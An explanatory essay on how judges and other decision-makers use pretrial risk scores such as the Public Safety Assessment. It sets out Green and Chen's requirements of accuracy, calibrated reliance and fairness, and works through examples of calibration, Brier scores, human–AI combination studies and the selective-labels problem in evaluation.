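# Deciding well with a risk score: judging accuracy, calibrated reliance and freedom from bias

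## Risk scores and the people who decide with them

A risk score is a computed estimate of the probability of an adverse outcome, which a person sees before making a decision. A lender sees the estimated chance that an applicant will default, a doctor the chance that a patient will fall ill, and a judge the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In criminal courts, the algorithm usually assigns points to each of a few recorded facts and adds them up. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on such tools and could identify only one machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

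However a risk score is produced, a person makes the decision, so the score's effect depends on how that person uses it. In 2019, the Harvard researchers Green and Chen proposed three requirements for people using a score in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They should predict more accurately with the score than without it, judge both its accuracy and their own and rely on it accordingly, and use it without bias.

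### One hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, an arrestee who has not yet been tried comes before a judge for a first appearance hearing. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to go free. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial there and describes the information the judge had. The judge always had a police officer's affidavit recounting the incident. The defence attorney sometimes added how long the arrestee had lived in the area and whether he had work and family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record. In even-numbered cases, the judge also received a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score now used in dozens of American jurisdictions.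 Judges in the four Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) have much less information, because they make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from either side.

The PSA estimates the risk of three outcomes. "Failure to appear" means that the person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means an arrest, citation or summons while the person is on release. The third outcome is a new arrest, citation or summons for a violent offence during that time. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about the current case and criminal record. It does not use race or gender.

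Suppose police arrest a man of 21 for theft. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year, and he has never served a jail sentence. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, give him these scores:

| Fact | This man | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
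|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | no | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | no | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | no | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, past two years | one | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court date, older | no | 0 | – | – |
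| Prior sentence to incarceration | no | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **What the judge sees** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

If he were 23 with the same record, he would lose the two points for age and his new-arrest score would drop to 4. (In a real case nobody may do this sum by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit it, to avoid human error.)

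The points come from about 750,000 past cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) explains that the developers kept the nine facts that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions. They then seem to have used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each fact changes the odds, and rounded the results to whole numbers.

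A score of 5 out of 6 is a rank, and converting it to a probability requires records of past outcomes. In New Jersey, 9% of people with the lowest new-arrest score received a new charge while on release, compared with 53% of people with the highest, according to the summaries in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*. The same scores may correspond to different rates elsewhere, because people miss court much more often in some counties than in others. Among people released, 16% missed court in Fulton County, Georgia, and 32.5% in Pierce County, Washington. Some courts show the judge a rate beside the score. For example, a sample from Fresno County pairs a failure-to-appear score of 1 with a success rate of 89%.

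Even with a good probability estimate, the judge has most of the decision to make. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene. Imai and colleagues point out that it does not estimate what an intervention would change. Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of missing court if released on a signed promise. If cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 40%, bail makes sense for at most the first, even though their scores are the same.

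Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much, and no data can settle that. Each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning PSA scores into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and milder than the judges' decisions in Utah.

### What it means for a score to be accurate

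Three measures come up often in this field. An invented group of 100 defendants, 30 of whom will miss court if released, can illustrate all three.

*Calibration* is the match between predicted and observed rates. A score that gives every one of the 100 a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between them. A second score puts 50 of them at 10% and the other 50 at 50%. If 5 people in the first group and 25 in the second miss court, this score is also perfectly calibrated, and it is clearly more useful.

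The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who will miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who will appear, with ties counting half. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The second score ranks 1,125 of them correctly and 125 the wrong way round, and it ties on 850, so its AUC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.74. The flat 30% score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. A perfect ranking would get 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the invented score would be slightly better than the real ones. They also note that very few validation studies report calibration, which is a problem for a judge who wants to read a score as a probability.

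The *Brier score* grades each prediction separately. In the version that Green and Chen use, higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant fails to appear and 0 if he appears. A prediction of 10% gets 0.99 when he appears and 0.19 when he does not. A prediction of 50% gets 0.75 either way. Averaged over the 100 defendants, the second score gets 0.83 and the flat 30% score gets 0.79. Predicting 0% for everybody would get 0.70, because false confidence lowers the result.

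Suppose a judge acts on the second score by setting bail for everyone with a 50% risk and releasing everyone with a 10% risk. Twenty-five of the people facing bail would have come to court anyway, and five of the people released will not come. That makes 30 mistakes in 100, as many as if the judge had released everybody, though of a different kind. Recalibration would not help, because 50% was the right figure for the group, even though each person in it either appears or doesn't. Similarly, in the New Jersey data, 47% of the people with the highest possible score picked up no new charge.

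### Person alone, score alone, person with the score

To decide whether a judge should have the score, researchers compare the accuracy of predictions made by the person alone, the score alone, and the person with the score. The score alone may be more accurate than judges alone and still fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they disregard it.

Green and Chen made all three comparisons with lay people recruited online, who read short profiles of real defendants. On the Brier score, people alone averaged 0.750, people who simply saw the risk score next to the profile averaged 0.774, and the risk score alone averaged 0.803. Seeing the risk score helped people, but they still did worse than the risk score alone. A participant who answered 50% every time would also have scored 0.750. Since 32.3% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again, a participant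 who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, slightly higher than people who saw the risk score.

The order was different in Dane County, where *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined a judge's decisions rather than stated probabilities. It counted a decision as wrong when the judge set bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble or released someone who would not have. The judge's error rate was the same with the PSA as without it. Always following the PSA's recommendation would have tended to produce more errors than the judge made, mostly by setting bail for people who did not need it.

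These two results can both be right. The online participants had little information that the formula lacked, while the judge had an affidavit and two lawyers. "Score alone" also meant a bare prediction in the experiment, but in the trial it meant a recommendation that included the county's tolerance for risk. Some of the recommendation's poor performance may therefore be due to the county's rule rather than the prediction.

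### Why a person stays in charge

Part of the answer is unrelated to accuracy. Imai and colleagues mention human agency and accountability, since somebody should answer for a decision that may keep a person in jail. Green and Chen add that fair procedure requires decisions people can correct, and that algorithms perform poorly in new or marginal circumstances. Courts have taken a similar line. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court told judges to exercise discretion over each defendant's score.

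The other part of the answer is that the person may know something the formula lacks, and the argument over this is old. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing "clinical" prediction, in which a professional combines the facts mentally, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. He had only about twenty studies, and he concluded that they strongly favoured the formula, as *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts. Later evidence supported his conclusion. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which counts 136 studies and says no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician.

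One reason is that a formula treats the same facts the same way every time, while people respond to fatigue, demeanour and whatever happens to be vivid. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, illustrates this. The researchers trained a model to imitate judges' bail decisions, and in simulation the model reduced crime more than the judges did.

Meehl quoted an objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport and took it seriously. Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that an individual may differ from the group. But a judge still has to decide, and without a fact that sets the defendant apart, the rate for people like him is the best guide. How much Allport's objection matters in practice therefore depends on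 how often such a fact is available.

Meehl's example of a good reason to overrule a formula is the broken leg. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. The clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account, and can safely predict that he will stay at home. The biographical article *Paul E. Meehl* explains that this is a good reason because anyone can establish the fact with near certainty and it leaves little doubt about the outcome. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information of that quality and should therefore rarely set a valid formula aside.

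Bail hearings produce some genuine "broken legs", cases where the judge knows a decisive fact that the score leaves out. In Dane County some people with a signature bond stay in jail anyway, because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. A judge who knows about the hold knows that the person will not be free to commit crimes in the community the following week, whatever the PSA score.

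Other facts only look like broken legs. Suppose a man of 30 with no record faces a first-degree violent charge. By the PSA's tables, he scores 1 on both scales and gets no violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges the problem and says that many jurisdictions tell judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases. That may be sensible policy, but the charge is a more doubtful basis for prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges tend to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge is serious, and to release high-risk people when it is minor. The charge is the most conspicuous fact in the file, and judges give it more weight than its predictive value justifies.

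### Too much trust and too little

People can rely on a risk score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can lead someone to miss an unusual fact that justifies overriding the score. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when the machine is the better predictor. It can lead someone to treat too many cases as exceptions to the score.

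Experimenters had found both too much and too little trust in algorithms well before the current generation of AI systems. Green and Chen reviewed some of these older studies in 2019. In some, people trusted algorithms that the experimenters had described as accurate but that actually presented random information. In others, people discounted algorithmic advice in favour of their own or other people's judgement, and forgave an error less readily when an algorithm had made it.

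Legal writers have worried mostly about automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of it in the court studies so far. Judges often override recommendations, and in one sentencing study the recommendations' influence shrank over time.

A high rate of disagreement is not enough to show that judges suffer from algorithm aversion instead. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. By the definition above, those departures would count as aversion only if the recommendation were the better guide. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it was significantly worse for missed court dates and new violent arrests.

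## The three requirements and the arguments for them

Courts, lenders and researchers had many standards for judging a risk score by 2019, and few for judging the person who uses one. Green and Chen meant their three requirements to fill that gap, and called them accuracy, reliability and fairness:

- Accuracy: people using the algorithm "should make more accurate predictions than they could without the algorithm".
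- Reliability: people "should accurately evaluate their own and the algorithm's performance". They should also "calibrate their use of the algorithm to account for its accuracy and errors".
- Fairness: people should show no bias over race, gender or any other sensitive attribute in how they interact with the algorithm.

Reliability makes two demands, self-assessment and calibrated reliance, and a person can meet either without the other. Self-assessment concerns what a judge believes about her own accuracy and the score's, while calibrated reliance concerns how she uses the score. She may know that the score predicts missed court dates better than she does and still go with her own impression of the defendant. Another judge may follow the score in just the right cases out of habit, without knowing how accurate it is.

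### The case for each requirement

Green and Chen call the accuracy requirement the most straightforward and argue for it in one sentence, saying that institutions typically introduce algorithms to improve predictions. If people predict no better with the score, it has failed at its purpose. This argument holds only where better prediction was the purpose. Green and Chen mention elsewhere in the paper that courts typically adopt risk scores with the explicit goal of detaining fewer people. A court could reach that goal with no gain in accuracy if the scores made its judges more willing to release people.

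They give three arguments for reliability. The main one is about correcting errors, and it can be set out in steps:

1. A risk score makes errors, especially in new or marginal cases.
2. The person is there partly to correct them.
3. Nobody can correct an error without noticing it, and noticing it takes some idea of how far to trust the score and how far to trust oneself.
4. Noticing an error changes nothing unless the person then gives the score less weight.
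5. So people should judge both accuracies and adjust their reliance to them.

The third step is ambiguous. Suppose a judge knows that the score is right about missed court dates 70% of the time and that she is right 60% of the time. She has evaluated both performances correctly, but if she knows only those averages, the sensible response is to follow the score every time, which corrects none of its errors. To correct them, she has to be able to tell which cases the score gets wrong. Green and Chen's wording seems to cover a judge who knows only the averages, but their argument works only if she can identify those cases.

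Their next argument is about minority groups, who often appear less in the data. A formula built from few records of a group may predict less accurately for its members, and a judge who can't tell when this happens will pass the extra errors on to them. This argument too has an unstated premise, that the judge predicts better than the formula in the cases where the formula is less accurate. She may not, because if she has seen few such defendants herself, her judgement suffers from the same shortage of examples.

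The last argument concerns responsibility. People who cannot evaluate a decision may feel less responsible for it, and others may hold them less accountable. Green and Chen cite earlier work on a "moral buffer", the sense of distance from one's own actions that an automated system can create. They also warn of a "moral crumple zone", where the operator takes blame that belongs to the people who built the system. The two dangers pull in different directions. It makes sense to hold a judge responsible for a score's errors if she could have spotted them, and much less sense if nobody in her position could. (Green later made a related point the basis of a case against policies that rely on human oversight.)

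Few people would dispute the principle behind the fairness requirement, that decisions should be free of prejudice. The user needs a separate rule because she can respond to the score in a biased way, which a check of the score alone would miss. Suppose a judge would put the risk at 30% for each of two defendants, one black and one white, and the score then gives both of them 50%. If she moves to 50% for the black defendant but only to 34% for the white one, the score's influence is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Green and Chen saw disparate interaction of this kind in an earlier experiment and again in the 2019 study.

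### Fair procedure asks for more

Green and Chen thought that a good decision requires more than accuracy. They appealed to procedural justice, the idea that the process of reaching a decision can be fair or unfair whatever the outcome. They drew on Leventhal's *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), a chapter on fairness in allocation. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, lists Leventhal's six criteria: consistency, the suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality.

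Accuracy and the suppression of bias clearly match two of the three requirements. Reliability supports correctability, at least for errors a judge can catch before she decides. Consistency fits less well, because every override gives up some consistency in the hope of a better answer. So a county that cares a lot about consistency has a reason to discourage even some correct overrides.

Representation has no counterpart. Tyler also describes an older distinction, from Thibaut and Walker in 1975, between control over the final decision and control over the process, meaning the chance to present evidence. In the Utah counties where judges make the first decision from paper files, the arrestee has no chance to present evidence at that stage, however well the judge uses the score.

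### Where the ideas came from

Reliability has been studied for longer than the other two requirements, mostly in research on pilots and plant operators. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people go wrong with automation, including misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. It roughly matches automation bias, while disuse roughly matches algorithm aversion.

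Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. This could happen with a violence flag. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested for a violent offence if released. The flag marks 20 of them and 97 of the other 970. A judge who releases everyone will find that 97 of the 117 flagged people, or about five in six, are not arrested for violence, and she may well start to ignore the flag. Yet 17% of the flagged people are arrested for violence, compared with 1% of the rest, so she would be losing useful information.

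Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed the research that followed. Their examples of too much trust include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their examples of too little trust include paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and described appropriate trust in three ways.

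Calibration of trust is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See credit the idea to Muir's 1987 work on decision aids and to a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a score is right 90% of the time about defendants with long records and 60% about those with short ones, and the two groups are equally common. A judge who trusts it to be right about 75% of the time for everybody is well calibrated on average, but her trust has no resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A judge with specific trust might rely on the scale for missed court dates more than on the violence flag, and rely on that scale less once the county starts sending text reminders before hearings.

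The argument about correcting errors depends on resolution and specificity, because they concern individual cases and not just averages. They are also harder to acquire in a courtroom than in a cockpit, where an operator often sees within minutes or hours whether the machine was right. A judge may wait months for the outcome of a case, and if she keeps someone in jail, she never learns whether he would have come to court.

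Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Green and Chen's reliability requirement has the same gap between judging a score correctly and acting on that judgement.

The requirement that people know how good their own decisions are comes from separate research on business software. *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration* proposed that designers should aim for a user whose confidence in a decision equals the decision's quality. This aim differs from making the decision better, because a user who is right 60% of the time and 60% confident fully meets it.

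Lee and See distinguish "trustworthy" automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, which people understand well enough to know when to rely on it. More capable algorithms are sometimes harder to understand, so Lee and See suggested that a simpler, less capable one might sometimes be better where results depend on people relying on it appropriately. This is a possible defence of the simple point tables that courts use, but only if judges do rely on them more appropriately than on more capable algorithms.

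### The clerk who copies the score

A clerk who has to predict which defendants will miss court or be arrested again could copy the risk score in every case without reading the file. By the averages in Green and Chen's experiment, copying would raise the Brier score of a clerk of ordinary ability from 0.750 to 0.803. He would then meet the accuracy requirement by a wider margin than the participants who looked at the risk score and thought about it.

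The clerk fails on self-assessment because he has formed no view of anybody's accuracy. Whether his reliance is calibrated is harder to judge. If he could never have told where his own judgement was better than the score, full reliance was the right amount, though he arrived at it without thinking. But his reliance does not respond to anything, so he would copy the score just as faithfully if it were broken or the county had loaded the wrong table. Green and Chen tested for calibrated reliance by checking whether a score's influence rose with the quality of its predictions. The clerk would fail that test because the score's influence on him never changes, even though he would predict more accurately than most of the people who took it.

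He meets the fairness requirement because he uses the score in the same way for black and white defendants, and so adds no bias of his own. But he doesn't correct any bias in the score either. If it overstates one group's risk by ten points, so does he. Green and Chen's wording is about how people *interact* with an algorithm, so a person can satisfy it fully and still make biased decisions.

If a judge corrects for the score's bias herself, calibrated reliance conflicts with freedom from bias. Suppose defendants in two groups receive a score of 40%. In the larger group, 40% of them miss court. In the smaller group, which contributed few records to the formula, only 30% do. A judge who knows this should accept the score for the larger group and lower it for the smaller one. Green and Chen describe this situation in their argument about minority groups. The judge would then be treating two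 people with the same score differently because of their group. One could reply that "unbiased" should mean free of *unjustified* differences, but then somebody has to decide which differences the evidence justifies, and an individual judge with a few dozen cases from the smaller group is badly placed to do it. It would be safer for the developers to correct the score and let the judge use it in the same way for everyone.

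A judge can also meet both parts of reliability and still fail the accuracy requirement. If she is better than the score in every kind of case and knows it, she rightly gives the score no weight and predicts exactly as well as she did before. She fails through no fault of her own, because the accuracy requirement is partly a test of the score. No skill in using the score will help if it contains nothing she didn't already know.

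Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for one group falls. If 70 of every 100 defendants belong to one group and the accuracy of predictions about them rises from 0.75 to 0.80, while accuracy for the other 30 falls from 0.75 to 0.72, the overall average still rises to 0.776, which meets the accuracy requirement on average.

### Beating the person, or beating both

The clerk predicts better than he would without the score, but no better than the score alone. Whether that is good enough depends on how demanding the accuracy requirement should be. The weak form, which is Green and Chen's, requires the person with the score to predict better than the person alone. The strong form requires the person with the score to predict better than both the person alone and the score alone. Lee and See thought appropriate trust could achieve the strong form.

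The two forms call for different abilities. Suppose a judge and a score each predict whether 100 defendants will come to court:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right** | 55 | 20 |
| **Score wrong** | 10 | 15 |

The score alone gets 75 right and the judge alone gets 65. They disagree about 30 people, and the score is right about 20 of those. If the judge follows the score in a share *r* of the disagreements, with no idea which ones to choose, she can expect to get this many right:

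55 + 20*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 65 + 10*r*

With *r* at 0.5 she gets 70. Any reliance level above zero meets the weak requirement, but none meets the strong one, since even at *r* = 1 she only ties with the score. To beat 75 she has to choose her overrides well. If she overrides the score 12 times and is right in 8 of them, she gains 8 correct predictions, loses 4 and finishes with 79. For yes-or-no predictions, overriding helps if more than half of the overrides are right. If she chose her overrides perfectly, she would reach 85.

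So a person can meet the weak requirement with no resolution, just by relying more on a better predictor. To meet the strong requirement, a person must be able to tell good predictions from bad ones. The argument about correcting errors was based on the assumption that people can do this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how often people meet each standard. MIT Sloan (2024), announcing its publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* that October, called it the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question. The researchers found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, mainly because they reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. The researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' g,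 which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
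| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, people met the weak requirement but not the strong one. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat inflated, because statistical checks suggested that studies finding one were more likely to be published. The same checks found no sign of publication bias in the shortfall against the better of the two.

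The last two rows matter most for risk scores. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. By the reasoning above, the hotel result would be expected if people had followed the AI in 78% of disagreements chosen at random, although they may have used a better strategy. The bird result is above the range that random choice could produce, so people must have used the AI's advice selectively or learned something from it.

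Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. But a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, and people may simply favor their own judgment. If so, they would come close to the best available result when they predict better than the AI and fall well short of it when they predict worse, even if they couldn't tell when to trust themselves. This could account for much of the gap between the two rows, but it would not explain why, when people were better than the AI, the two together did better on average than either alone.

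The averages also combine very different results. About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two came from something other than sampling error. The experiments involved doctors, students and online workers doing many kinds of task, and few resembled a bail hearing. Neither explanations of the AI's output nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference overall. Dividing the work in advance, with each side doing the part it was better at, looked more promising, but only three experiments had tried it and their combined result could have been chance. The AI systems all predate the middle of 2023, but that matters less for courts because they mostly use point tables rather than the latest AI.

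Courts may have good reason not to adopt the strong requirement, or to keep a judge who fails it. Experimenters can identify the better of the two once the results are in, but a county choosing a system may not know which it is. Formulas have a long record of beating professionals, but relying on that record would have misled anyone in Dane County, where the PSA's recommendation tended to do worse than the judge. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the weak standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as is the case for most risk scores.

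They also note that a single accuracy figure gives every error the same weight. Suppose a score used alone makes 20 errors, 2 of them disastrous and 18 minor, while a person using the score makes 23 errors, 1 disastrous and 22 minor. If a disaster is ten times as bad as a minor error, using the score alone causes 38 units of harm, and having the person use it causes 32. Involving her is therefore worthwhile even though she is less accurate than the score alone.

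### Is good judgement valuable in itself?

Judges in two counties could predict equally well while using the risk score differently. Suppose judges in the first county always follow the score, while those in the second weigh it in each case and their good overrides improve accuracy only as much as their bad ones reduce it. Whether the second county is any better depends on why self-assessment and calibrated reliance matter.

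On one view the requirements matter only for their results, so the counties are equally good, and the first is cheaper to run. Green and Chen's main argument for reliability is of this kind, since its reason for judging the score is to correct errors. If people make more errors than they correct, the argument gives them no reason to keep trying. It would then support a narrow rule instead, such as Paul Meehl's advice to overrule a formula only for a rare, decisive fact like a broken leg.

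On the other view, the defendant in the second county has received something the defendant in the first has not, because somebody considered his case and can answer for the decision. The argument about responsibility belongs to this view. There is evidence that people value being treated this way. MacCoun (2005) describes three decades of research showing that citizens care deeply about how a dispute is resolved, even when they lose and even when the procedure they want is slow or costly.

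This evidence shows that people want a hearing and an honest explanation, which supports some parts of the second view better than others. Neither requires the judge to be good at estimating her own accuracy, and being good at it doesn't guarantee either. A judge could listen carefully and explain herself clearly while being badly overconfident. Even a clerk who only copied out the score could let a defendant challenge its inputs, for instance by showing that he was in hospital on the day he missed court.

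Self-assessment has some value of its own in giving reasons. If a judge tells a defendant that she set bail because the score is dependable in cases like his, without knowing whether that is true, she has not given him a real reason. She owes it to him to know enough about the score to say this honestly. The reliability requirement demands much more than that, and most of the rest has to be justified by results.

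### What the requirements leave out

Green and Chen say that their list is not comprehensive and that in some contexts other concerns may matter more. The list does not cover whether the context of a decision is just, or whether an algorithm should advise on that decision at all. For example, someone who thinks that no one should be jailed for being unable to pay bail would still object to a bail system in which judges' reliance on the algorithm was well calibrated.

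All three are also requirements on the person using the score, who usually did not choose it. Parasuraman and Riley called it "abuse" when the designers and managers who do make such choices automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the result. They thought that abuse encouraged both misuse and disuse. If a county gives its judges a score with no record of how it performs locally, the judges will find it nearly impossible to calibrate their reliance on it.

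A score can change how people understand a decision as well as how they make it. Green and Chen worry that it draws attention to the parts of a complex decision that involve prediction. At a bail hearing, a judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of missing court may think harder about whether he is a 4 or a 5, and less about whether a phone call the day before would get him to court. This shift in attention would not violate any of the three requirements, because the prediction of his risk could still be perfectly accurate.

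American criminal procedure adds demands that better prediction cannot meet, such as defendants' right to hear and challenge the claims against them. Green and Chen also point out that the law often rejects rules based on accurate statistical generalisations in favour of treating people as individuals. They acknowledge that their experiment may have exaggerated the importance of accuracy by turning each decision into a prediction task.

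## Setting up a test: the outcome, the comparison and the 2019 experiment

To test whether people meet the three requirements, an evaluator must choose an outcome to check predictions against and decide how to handle people whose outcome nobody observed. The evaluator also needs a comparison group that doesn't see the score, and a way to reward participants for stating their real estimates. Each choice can change the result, even when people use the score in the same way.

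### Which outcome counts

Green and Chen asked participants to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In their data, 20.3% of released defendants missed court, 15.0% had a new arrest and 29.8% had at least one of the two, so about 5.5% had both. Combining the outcomes gives participants a single probability to estimate, but it counts a forgotten hearing the same as an arrest for robbery. A judge who cares mainly about robbery may look inaccurate on this measure even if she judges the risk of robbery well. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also stress that researchers should specify which consequences matter to the decision-maker.

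An arrest isn't proof of a crime either. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses models trained on convictions instead, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. The researchers accepted that crimes without a conviction would then be missing from the data.

Arrest and conviction records don't show how many people offended. If 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit a crime while on release, and police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. Someone who predicts 20% for everybody is right about behaviour, but when predictions are scored against arrests, someone who predicts 10% and 5% gets a better Brier score by reproducing the difference in policing. Using convictions instead would not remove the difference, because a conviction normally starts with an arrest.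 Missed court dates are less affected because the court itself sees who is absent.

### When nobody knows the outcome

A court must release a defendant to find out whether he would return to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out.

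D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If his model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. If the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. He could therefore tell from the records whether a stricter rule would have avoided defaults, but not whether a more generous one would have caused them.

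The rate of missed court dates among released defendants can be far from the rate if everyone were released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court. The rate among released people is 20%. If all 100 had been released, the rate could have been anything from 14%, if everyone in jail would have come to court, to 44%, if none of them would. A formula built from such records has the same limitation, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because it estimates the risk among people whom a judge thought fit to release, which may differ from the risk among everyone who comes before the judge.

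One of several remedies, known as contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 100 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 people, 25 of whom miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, 18 of whom miss court. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores. If 14 of the remaining 70 missed court, then choosing by the score would have worked better than the strict judge's choices. The method requires judges with comparable cases, and it provides no outcomes for the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

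Another remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes work by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who assumed a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers would consistently have turned the person down. This method treats agreement among judges as evidence that they are right, so it cannot reveal a mistake they share, such as overreacting to a serious current charge.

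An evaluator could also assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers from an assumption of this kind. It gets only a range when the judge saw things that the records leave out, as judges at bail hearings usually do. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) offers a way to narrow such ranges by making fuller use of the recorded facts.

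The neatest solution is a randomised trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that if chance decides whether the judge sees the score, the evaluator can measure how much the score changes her error rate without knowing the error rate itself. An invented trial shows why, with 1,000 defendants in each half:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 120 | 130 |
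| Released, came to court | 580 | 620 |
| Jailed | 300 | 250 |

Call the number of people in each half who would come to court if released *N*. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. Her errors are the released people who missed court plus the jailed people who would have come:

Errors without the score = 120 + (*N* − 580)

Errors with the score = 130 + (*N* − 620)

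Subtracting the first from the second gives −30 whatever *N* is, so the score prevents 30 errors per 1,000 cases. The calculation also requires that the defendant does not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change how he behaves.

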